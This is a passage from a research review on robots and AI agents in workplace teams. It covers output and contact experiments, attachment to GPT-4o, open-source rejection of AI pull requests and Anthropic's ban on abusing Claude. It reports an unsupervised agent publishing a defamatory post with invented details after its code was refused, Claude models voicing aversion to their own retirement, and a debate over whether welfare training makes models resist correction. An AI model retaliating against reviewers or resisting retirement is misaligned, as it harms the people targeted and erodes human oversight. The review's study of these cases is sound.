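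The participant who apologised had told the researchers that Snackbot had no feelings, so the apology was probably meant at least partly for the officemate. People who are kind to a robot in front of colleagues may be showing what they are like as colleagues, so their kindness is weak evidence of attachment.

People also became friendlier to Snackbot over time. They called it a friend, or spoke of themselves and the robot as "us", in 13% of early conversations and 25% of later ones. Lee and colleagues write that people also smiled more and became less likely to grab their snacks before Snackbot invited them to, but their printed averages for both show the opposite, so it is unclear which way either behaviour changed.

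Snackbot's later conversations with half of the participants were personal. It mentioned their favourite snacks, said it had missed them or apologised for breaking down in front of them. This made some people feel special, but it also led to comparisons with how it treated colleagues. One participant felt "a little jealous" when Snackbot praised a colleague for always being in her office.

People also saw favouritism where there was none. In a hallway with five participants, colleagues decided that Snackbot had a "crush" on one of them. They pointed to the order of its visits and to the time it mistakenly asked for her at someone else's door. They also thought it talked to her most, but recordings showed that it spoke no more words to her than to the others. So equal treatment may not prevent jealousy unless people can see that it is equal.

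The jealousy seems to have been mild and partly a joke, and Lee and colleagues do not describe any quarrels over it. Snackbot also brought people together. In that usually quiet hallway, people began to look forward to "Snackbot days", when they came out to chat and laugh. In a shared laboratory, people entertained each other by impersonating absent colleagues when Snackbot delivered their snacks. The free food may have caused some of this sociability, and a person with a snack trolley might have had a similar effect.

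### Favouring a robot over people in another group

Some of Snackbot's customers came to treat it as a member of the workplace and defended it from criticism. In their review of robots in groups, Sebo and colleagues cite research in which people rated a robot in their own group more positively than one in another group and saw it as more humanlike.

Marlena Fraune and colleagues studied competitions between mixed teams of humans and robots. Participants favoured robots on their own team over humans on the opposing team, but they also favoured their human teammates over their robot teammates. The finding therefore does not suggest that people will become more loyal to a robot than to a human colleague.

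Whether people treat a robot as one of "us" appears to depend partly on whether the task puts them on the same side. Fraune's participants shared a side with the robot, whereas in the games where groups were greedier and more competitive toward robots than individuals were, the robot was an opponent or a separate player.

This favouritism differs from the subgroups that You and Robert proposed because it disadvantages people outside the team and does not require a bond with a particular robot. If the Danish kitchen staff had thought of the robots as part of their team, for example, they might have become angrier with the porters. Encouraging each department to adopt its own robot might therefore make departments more united internally but less considerate of each other. However, Fraune's teams were competing in a game, and departments that depend on each other may behave differently.

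### Whether the team's work improves

Most of these effects appeared only in how people talked or in their ratings. The main result of the conflict experiment concerned what people noticed, and the blame experiments found differences in how people rated the robot. In the railway game, Sebo and colleagues fixed every team's result at 22 successful rounds out of 30 so that all teams would face the same number of failures, which meant they could not test whether the vulnerable robot improved performance. Lee and colleagues did not measure the office workers' output, though one participant said they had run out of a meeting with their boss to be at their desk when Snackbot arrived.

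The moving microphone is the best example of a robot improving both conversation and results. Tennent and colleagues report that it improved problem solving, and that groups with more even backchannelling solved the problem better. But the second finding is a correlation, and groups that understood the problem well may have found it easier to respond to each other. The experiment therefore does not establish that more even backchannelling led to better solutions. If it did lead to them, moving the microphone at random should also have helped, since that was not clearly worse at evening out the backchannelling.

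When machines divided work unequally, teams performed better but teammates' relationships got worse. In the Tetris experiment, pairs with unequal turns scored 896 points on average and pairs with equal turns scored 548. Claure and colleagues suggest that players who shared the turns equally may have followed incompatible strategies. A player with 90% of the turns could follow one plan, and these players scored 27.8 points per turn, compared with 10.1 for players with equal turns.

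The advantage is less certain for pairs who believed an AI system was dividing the turns. Among them, the unequal pairs scored about 194 points more, with a standard error of 175, which is compatible with no difference. The published table marks this result as highly significant, but these figures do not support that.

In the tower experiment, heights did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The estimated difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a real difference that large. If Jung and colleagues subtracted the groups in the same order as they did for relationship satisfaction, the unequal pairs built the taller towers, as in Tetris.

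A robot programmed to maximise immediate output might give most of the work to one person and make the other feel left out. Jung and colleagues warn that this could reduce performance later, because teams with poor relationships tend to work less well. The single-session experiments could not test this. Researchers would need to keep the same pairs and division of work for several weeks and see whether the person with less work starts withholding help or ideas.

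## What AI agents do to output and contact in human teams

An AI agent can write in the same chats and documents as everyone else on a team, and it can take over things that colleagues used to do for each other, such as reviewing a draft or finding a file. Output may rise as a result, but colleagues have fewer reasons to talk. The largest experiment on output paired one person with one agent, so the evidence on colleagues who share an agent comes from smaller and less direct studies.

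### How an agent takes part in a team's work

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes "Team Agent", an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account, and an administrator on each team chose which folders, documents and software bug lists it could open.

People tagged the agent in the team chat to give it a task, such as summarising what they had missed or adding a comment to a bug report. The agent also followed the chat and could file a bug, schedule a meeting or start a document without being asked when the conversation seemed to call for one. Each team's agent had its own memory, which kept private conversations out of the group chat. Anyone could add "#NoAgent" to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it.

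A team can also share the job of instructing its agents. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) followed a small scientific team that kept shared background information and specifications for its AI system and wrote prompts together. Whether or not the team shares this job, a person can delegate a task to the agent and check the result instead of doing the task or asking a colleague.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

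In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people recruited online to work with either another person or an AI agent (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2026). Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a workspace where both partners could chat, write text, and choose or generate images. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit a finished advertisement. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI agent until afterwards.

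The teams made 11,024 advertisements, which other people then rated.

| Measure | Teams with an agent, compared with teams of two people |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Text quality (1 to 7) | 0.33 higher |
| Image quality (1 to 7) | 0.13 lower |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking (1 to 7) | No clear difference |
| Variety of the text | Lower |

The published figures imply that people made about 5.8 advertisements each with an agent and 3.8 each with a human partner. Two people working together therefore made about 7.7, more than one person with an agent, but two people who each had an agent would have made about 11.6 in total.

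It is unclear how much of this gain came from the agent. In human pairs, both partners had to confirm each submission, while a person with an agent could decide alone. Someone working without a partner would also have avoided waiting for confirmation, but Ju and Aral did not include such a group. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so newer agents may not share its weakness with images.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements from teams with and without an agent performed about equally well. Advertisements with better text had slightly more clicks, and those with better images had a slightly lower cost per click. Ju and Aral estimated that the better text from teams with an agent would have produced only about 1.5% more clicks, which is too small a difference for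 the test to detect.

### Messages and delegation

Ju and Aral report that about 45% of people's messages to an agent concerned the task, compared with 36% of messages to a human partner, a relative increase of 25%. Interpersonal (social or emotional) messages made up about 49% of messages to an agent, compared with 59% of messages to a human partner, a relative decrease of 18%.

People also sent 62% more messages in total when their partner was an agent, so they probably sent more interpersonal messages even though these made up a smaller share of the total. Multiplying the averages suggests that people sent about a third more interpersonal messages to an agent than to a person, and about twice as many task messages. This estimate is rough because people who sent many messages may have divided them differently from people who sent few. Still, the experiment does not show that people working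 with an agent made fewer friendly remarks.

People also left more of the writing to an agent. It did 58% of the text editing, compared with 50% for a human partner, which is the average in any two-person team by definition. People made 62% fewer edits themselves when working with an agent. The 58% is less certain than the 50% because Ju and Aral counted any sudden insertion of more than ten characters as the agent's work, which could include text a person had pasted.

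Pairs of people who devoted a larger share of their messages to friendly conversation tended to make more advertisements. The conversation may have helped, but this is a correlation, and pairs that were working well may simply have had more time to chat. Ju and Aral state that the relationship was negative when a person worked with an agent, but the coefficient they cite (−4.80) is the difference between the two kinds of team. Adding it to the coefficient for pairs of people (4.25) gives −0.55, which is close to zero, so chatting with the agent had little connection with output.

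The people paired with each other were also strangers, not colleagues, and only 58% of them leaned toward believing that their partner was human. People may be less friendly to a partner they suspect is a machine than to a colleague they know, so the experiment may understate the difference between a colleague and an agent.

The experiment's most important limit for the study of teams is that every team with an agent contained only one person. It can therefore show what happens when an agent takes a colleague's place, but not how two colleagues treat each other once an agent joins them.

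### Working alone or in pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which some pairs of people shared an AI system. Each of the 791 professionals who took part spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had a commercial specialist and a research and development specialist, who worked together by video call and mostly did not know each other.

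The AI system was a chatbot based on GPT-4 that responded to prompts. It was not an AI agent in the strict sense, because it did not act in the team's files on its own. Experts rated the ideas without knowing how people had worked on them. The table gives quality and emotion in standard deviations above or below the average for people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Quality | Chance of a top-10% idea | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
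|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Giving AI to a pair helped less than giving it to one person, and pairs with AI were not significantly better than pairs without it (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the most top-rated ideas, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

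AI also broadened the ideas of people working alone. Without it, research and development specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. When people who rarely did product development worked alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs that included someone who did this work regularly.

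The researchers report that ideas from pairs without AI clustered at the technical and commercial ends, perhaps because one partner dominated, and that AI made the spread more even. The evidence for two clusters is weak, since pairs without AI scored 0.564 on a coefficient where values above about 0.555 usually indicate two clusters.

A specialist who can get commercial advice from a chatbot has less reason to call a commercial colleague. The experiment did not follow people back to their ordinary jobs, so it cannot show whether they called colleagues less often. But one result suggests they might lose a colleague's help in choosing between ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs using AI. The researchers suggest that AI tends to approve of ideas that a human partner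 would question. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the original five were better.

### Why a better mood is not a bond

People who used AI at Procter & Gamble reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement over the task, and less anxiety, frustration and distress. The researchers conclude that AI can fill part of the social role of a teammate. But they asked people only how they felt, not how they felt about anyone or anything in particular.

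The researchers also did not ask the pairs how close they felt or whether they wanted to work together again, so the answers they did collect are not evidence of cohesion. Two teammates could be excited about their idea without feeling close to each other. Mood also improved among people who worked alone with AI and had no teammate to feel close to.

The answers are also weak evidence of attachment to the AI. Nobody asked participants whether they would mind if the company replaced the chatbot with another that worked equally well. Relief at finishing a hard task more easily would produce the same answers. Participants had also enrolled partly to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it had another reason to enjoy the day. The people whose mood improved most also tended to raise their expectations of using AI at work, but that could just mean they found it useful.

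The researchers point out that less frustration during a session does not always mean better collaboration, because some disagreement helps people explore ideas. To find out whether AI brings colleagues closer, they would have had to ask about the relationship itself over weeks rather than in one day.

### Asking colleagues for help

Colleagues often get to know each other by asking for and giving help, and AI could make that help less necessary. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested this with 248 American office workers who regularly used AI. Each read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due that day, in which the worker had done a task either with or without AI. Participants then rated how likely they were to value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback.

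Participants' average intention to seek help was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the scenario involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and smaller for checking work (0.26). It was not significant for finding information or for getting reassurance about one's own view. One participant said that AI could not fully replace reassurance from a colleague who had been on the same project.

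Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more. Intentions to seek help were 0.31 points higher when the worker used AI in a shared workspace than when they used it privately. Together, the two results imply that, compared with no AI, private use lowered intentions by about 0.39 points and shared use by about 0.09. Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background and would see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves.

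Whether the AI assisted with the task or completed it made no significant difference. This suggests that having another source of help is enough to make people less inclined to ask a colleague.

Chow and colleagues measured what people expected to do in an imaginary office. A real worker with a deadline might ask a colleague for help even with AI available, or might not ask even without it. Scores on their "colleague connection" scale also fell by about 0.25 points, but the scale measured whether people would be comfortable involving the colleague in the task and would rather work without them. People can prefer to finish a presentation alone and still be close to their colleagues. Colleagues may also prefer getting fewer requests, since they would be interrupted less.

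According to Chow and colleagues' summary, earlier research by Tang and colleagues (2023) found that employees who often used AI at work were lonelier, slept worse and drank more alcohol. But using AI also made them want more company, which led them to help colleagues more. This suggests that AI use does not always make people withdraw.

These findings are compatible, because a lonely employee may look for chances to help colleagues while needing less help from them. But if everyone on the team uses AI, few colleagues may want that help. Neither finding shows how the total amount of contact in a team changes, which would require records from all its members.

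### When several people share an agent

In an earlier laboratory experiment, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski replaced a human teammate with an automated one. Team performance fell even though the machine was better at the task, according to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which attributes the fall to lower trust and failures of coordination. In Ju and Aral's study, by contrast, people with an agent produced more. One possible reason for the difference is that people making advertisements could accept or rewrite the agent's text at their own pace, whereas teammates who have to act together must anticipate each other.

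People may also talk less when one team member is an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which an AI agent filled one role. People spoke less often and more briefly in the teams with the agent, and the agent talked more than they did. The researchers suggest that the reduced communication may have lowered performance. People may also have spoken less because the task was going badly, or because the agent was already saying what they would have said.

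A supportive agent may do little to make people more comfortable with each other. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that psychological safety was not significantly higher in groups with a supportive AI member than in groups with no AI. The groups' creative performance did not differ significantly either.

Differences seen in a first session can later reverse, however. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of university students, each working with the same agent over five weeks in chats of about ten minutes. In nine teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members to contribute. Teams with the encouraging agent rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did in the first session, but higher by the last session analysed (p = 0.015 for the change).

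The agent may have gradually helped quieter students to join in. But students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful throughout, and teams that found their agent less helpful reported more improvement in their collaboration. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest that students may have bonded by coping with an unhelpful agent together. With only 17 teams, the study could not separate this from the effect of the agent's role.

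The students also expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to the agent than when replying to each other. This does not show whether the agent reduced contact between students, because every team had an agent.

The most direct evidence on established colleagues sharing an agent comes from the teams that used Team Agent. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams. Some said the agent helped colleagues reach each other. One interviewee had posted a design document in the chat, but it was overlooked. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found this one, and the lead approved it.

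Others said the agent got in the way. It treated ordinary differences of opinion as conflicts and suggested meetings, so two colleagues had to decline a meeting neither wanted. It also commented on supposed errors in documents that were just older versions, and developers lost part of a morning to the notifications.

The agent could also make it seem that someone was already helping. One person said that when the agent responded to a request in the chat, colleagues stayed silent "because they assume someone is handling it", although the agent was not solving the problem. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when they think others will.

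Some people moved their conversations elsewhere, including one team that discussed hiring in a separate chat the agent could not read. One person wanted a space without the agent to preserve some independence, and another suspected that their team had been using its main chat less since the agent arrived. Moving to a private chat reduces contact in the main one but not necessarily overall, and colleagues who talk there may even become closer. Anyone they leave out would lose contact with them, much like people outside the subgroups that researchers have looked for in teams with robots.

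These are people's impressions, and Qadri and colleagues did not check them against message records. The company's teams and their agents had exchanged more than 41,000 messages, but that total cannot show a decline without a count from before the agents arrived. Researchers could find out whether an agent reduces contact by giving agents to some established teams at random and recording how often members of all the teams wrote to each other before and after. The records would have to include private chats, or a team that had moved its conversations there would look like one that had stopped talking.

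Clearer responsibility might prevent some of the coordination problems. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 simulated sessions in which teams analysed data. Adding members could lower performance when nothing organised their work. Performance improved when the team had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. Software also played the human members, so the simulation couldn't show whether real colleagues would resent waiting for approval or stop talking to each other.

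## Attachment and hostility toward AI agents

People can grow fond of AI agents, insult them or refuse to work with them even though agents have no bodies, because only some of the causes that researchers found in teams with robots depend on a body. Most of the direct evidence comes from outside offices. It concerns people who protested when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT model, and volunteers who maintain free software and have to deal with AI-written code.

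### Which causes carry over from robots

Carpenter and her participants attributed attachment partly to the robot's body and movement, the long hours operators spent controlling it, and the danger it faced for them. None of these causes apply to an office agent, but several others apply to both agents and robots.

| Cause | Robot | AI agent in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Drives, reaches and gets stuck | None |
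| Self-extension | The operator steers it | Weaker, because people delegate tasks instead of steering |
| Danger | Goes where a person would have gone | None in ordinary office work |
| Name and personality | Users mostly invent them | The company or the user can write them into the agent |
| Memory | Mostly the user's own | The agent can recall earlier work and conversations |
| Group membership | A name, a uniform, a place in the truck | An account and a place in the team chat |
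| Obstruction | Blocks hallways | Fills chats with notifications |
| Extra work | Loading, cleaning and rescue | Instructing and checking |
| Fear of losing a job | Yes | Yes |

Self-extension may still occur with AI agents, in a different form. Someone who writes an agent's personality and instructions might come to see it as partly their own, much as building a robot's head made people fonder of the robot in You and Robert's bottle-race experiment.

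An agent can also do things that bomb-disposal technicians valued in each other but could not get from a robot, such as offering a second opinion or responding to criticism after a job. This may make an agent easier to accept as a colleague. But the technicians attributed their loyalty to hard training and shared danger, neither of which is part of an agent's work in an office.

People cannot physically attack an agent that has no body, but they can insult it, as they did the virtual robot in Keijsers and Bartneck's experiment.

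### What it means to lose an agent

An agent consists of a model (the trained system that produces its words and actions), a name, instructions, a memory and access to files. If a company replaces only the model, the agent keeps its name and its record of past work but may write and behave differently.

Attachment to a robot can be tested by asking whether the person would accept an identical machine in its place. This test does not work for an AI agent, because every copy of a model is identical and thousands may run at once. A better test is to ask whether the person would accept a different model that did the work equally well and kept the same name and memories.

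Some people would not consider an agent the same if its underlying model were replaced. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user of OpenAI's GPT-4o who had named an agent Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this person, the model mattered more than the name or the shared history.

Others have tried to save their conversation history. In July 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed user-built humanlike agents on the day new rules on such services took effect. According to *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") (冷杉RECORD, 2026), some users copied years of conversations into programs on their own computers. Others refused because they believed the agent would not be the same after the move. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes similar attempts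 in the United States.

Copies matter for teams because two teams can use the same model while their agents remember different things. A person attached to the shared history would find the other team's agent unfamiliar, but someone attached to the model's manner would be content with any copy. That person could lose the manner only if the company withdrew the model, and everyone else who used the model would lose it on the same day. When a bomb-disposal team loses a robot, no large group of other users shares the loss, and the team has no company to petition for the robot's return.

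### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, but restored it within days after users protested. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o was mainly a chatbot and not strictly an AI agent. The protests therefore show how people respond to losing a model they talk to, but are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to losing one that works in their team's files.

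Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and some users wrote of grief or losing a friend. About 13% expressed dependence on it for work and other tasks.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count toward two reasons.

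| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Only the first and last of these reasons clearly suggest a bond. A person who prefers GPT-4o's style may just want a better product. Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, so some may be in the wrong category.

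Neither collection shows how common such feelings are, because both include only accounts that posted under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Before the final withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) stated that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so most had evidently moved on to other models. That figure probably understates demand among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

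*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The study avoids the hashtag but still relies on enthusiasts. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 arrived. On the forum for Replika, a companion app, it rose from 13% to 38% after the app removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

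The smaller rise for ChatGPT may mean that people bond less with a general assistant than with a companion. But OpenAI had announced its update in advance, while Replika's came abruptly, and some negative posts may be complaints about wrong answers rather than a lost relationship. Among posts that expressed a loss, about 15% of those on ChatGPT and 20% of those on Replika also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", but the researchers did not assess anyone clinically.

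In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model was withdrawn. It described a proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that supporters could run it themselves. In November, users complained again when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that they considered its replacement inferior, which is a complaint about quality and not clear evidence of a bond.

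### People who used the model for work

Of this evidence, the posts that mention work describe the situations most like an office. One person told OpenAI that GPT-4o had been "my partner in my creative business" and that losing it without notice had hurt the business. Someone in that position has a practical reason to object, as Brady did when he dreaded learning a new robot.

Dependence and affection often appeared together. Of the 192 posts in which Lai found dependence on the model for tasks, 93 (48%) also expressed attachment, compared with 24% of the other posts. The pattern was similar in Wu's data, where 63% of the posts that cited personal support and a history of working together also cited trust and the relationship, compared with 33% of the other posts that gave a reason.

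The overlap between attachment and collaboration in these posts fits the idea that shared work can produce a bond even when the agent has no body and the people face no danger. People who were already fond of the model may also have described ordinary tasks as collaboration. Longer posts have more room for both subjects, which would create some overlap even if the two were unrelated. Wu's category covers study and everyday decisions as well as jobs.

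Employees may have less say than private customers over which model they use. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that business workspaces move to the newest models automatically and can turn on older ones only for a limited period. Lai reproduces a post from someone "stuck on a teams account" who had lost access to GPT-4o and, with it, an agent called Solace.

Lai found that posts describing the change as forced were much more likely to demand rights (16 of 31, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no such language) but no more likely to express grief. The 31 posts are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that anger at having no choice differs from attachment. An employer that replaced a team's agent without asking might therefore face protest from people who did not care about the agent.

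Frequent replacement may also prevent bonds from forming. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company retired GPT-5.1 within a month after GPT-4o. Workers whose model changes every few months are in a similar position to the Ukrainian crews whose robots last three or four missions, unless the agent's name and memory can sustain a bond.

None of these studies followed a team whose employer withdrew its agent, so they cannot show whether colleagues grieve together, whether the loss affects their work, or whether they would keep using a worse model out of loyalty. A company could learn this by moving some teams to a new model before others and asking employees how attached they are to the current one before announcing the change.

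### Refusing AI's work in open-source projects

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it, called pull requests. A small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, decides whether to accept each one. Maintainers receive contributions from AI agents and from people who use AI, and anyone can see when they refuse one.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", "AI spam" or something similar. It found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me".

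The labels are contemptuous, but they appeared in only 76 of the projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of the pull requests. Raskin and colleagues would have missed any pull requests that maintainers closed without such a label. The target of the contempt is also unclear. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed using AI, so a maintainer often could not know whether an agent or a careless person had done the work.

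An unexplained rejection is weak evidence of hostility. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of them. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), reviewers gave no explanation for 38.8% of rejections and cited distrust of AI-written code in only 1.8%. Some maintainers may have left their distrust unstated, but busy maintainers also ignore human contributors.

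The projects' written rules suggest that most maintainers object to careless or unsupervised work more than to AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbade it. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code. Of the 188 countermeasures the policies listed against poor AI work, 48% were closing pull requests aggressively, 21% were banning users, and 14% were forbidding fully autonomous agents. A few projects publicly shamed offenders.

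This resembles the complaints about hospital robots that staff had to load and rescue. An agent can write a change in minutes, which saves time for the person who sent the agent, but a maintainer then has to spend time reading the change.

Open-source maintainers can openly reject an agent's code, which leaves a record. Employees who have been told to use an agent may resist covertly instead, for example by withholding documents from it, giving it poor instructions or quietly redoing its work. The Danish kitchen staff hid their robots' failures by redoing the work. Counts of rejected code don't capture this kind of sabotage. To measure it, researchers would have to ask workers anonymously about specific acts, check the answers against the agent's records where possible, and separate sabotage from legitimate caution about private files.

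### When an agent attacked a maintainer

Conflict with an AI agent can also develop in ways that conflict with a delivery robot does not. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a task the project had labelled a "good first issue", meaning one suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

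The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", according to his account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had researched his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it presented invented details as fact. It later apologised.

The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and denied ordering the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the file that defined the agent's personality. The file contains a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The operator admitted that they had barely supervised the agent and usually told it to answer comments itself.

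Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He based this partly on the agent's 59 hours of activity without a long break and on how quickly it produced long posts. These are one person's estimates, and the operator's story cannot be verified. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical of such agents in general and notes that people had posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

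Shambaugh closed the request because of a rule about supervision, but the agent's post, whoever was responsible for it, attributed the decision to dislike of AI. A manager who assumes that anyone refusing an agent's work is prejudiced would make the same mistake. The case shows that an agent with a public account can harm a person's reputation after a routine refusal, which neither TUG nor Baxter could have done. It does not show how a team treats its own agent, since this one belonged to a stranger and had no history with the project.

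### Protecting agents from abuse

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction or research. The ban also applies to work tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can end an extreme conversation in the programming tool Claude Code as well as in the chat service.

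How often people abuse Claude is unknown. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, though some models have been able to do so since August 2025. Even those figures would miss most insults, because Claude ends a conversation only as a last resort.

Anthropic justifies the ban as a precaution. The company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to warrant care. Goa reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 later gave itself 15% to 20%. The model's own estimate adds little evidence, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the matter as uncertain. The case for the ban doesn't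 depend on an exact figure, because if there is any real chance that Claude can suffer, banning pointless cruelty prevents some of that possible suffering and takes almost nothing away from users.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He also rejects the claim that caution about AI welfare carries little risk, because a model trained to think it may be conscious could come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and people might then be unable to control it. He returned to the subject in a podcast interview, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he considers Anthropic's approach a dangerous mistake. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he would oppose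 similar measures at Microsoft.

Suleyman's argument about control applies more to training than to the ban, because a company could forbid customers to torment its model without teaching the model anything about its own moral status. Letting the model end conversations involves both policies, and a model that has learned to leave when users mistreat it might also leave when it shouldn't. Anthropic limits this risk by having Claude end conversations only as a last resort, and not when the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

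Experiments could test whether welfare training makes models harder to control, by training otherwise identical models with and without welfare passages and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown. The matplotlib case makes Suleyman's worry somewhat plausible, since a few lines about not backing down may have contributed to the agent's behaviour. However, those lines were instructions to resist people and did not mention welfare.

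Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that retiring models wrongs them and may make later models less trustworthy. The essay cites older Claude models, which expressed a strong aversion to their own retirement when asked. Newer models express less aversion, which Starlight suspects is a sign of damage. These answers cannot test the theory if both strong and weak aversion count as signs of harm. They may also reflect the models' training instead of a preference.

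### Concern for the people who see the abuse

A team may have reason to discourage abuse of its agent even if Suleyman is right that the agent feels nothing. In a shared chat, colleagues read the insults too. The person who wrote the agent's instructions may take the insults personally, and a junior colleague may worry about being treated the same way.

Anthropic's ban does little for these people, because it concerns the model. Swearing at the agent every morning over a real fault is probably within the rules, even if everyone on the team finds it unpleasant, while tormenting an agent for hours in a private conversation may break the rules without upsetting any colleague. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a public debate over whether the company was treating software like a person. An employer can ask staff to keep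 a shared chat civil without taking a side in that debate.

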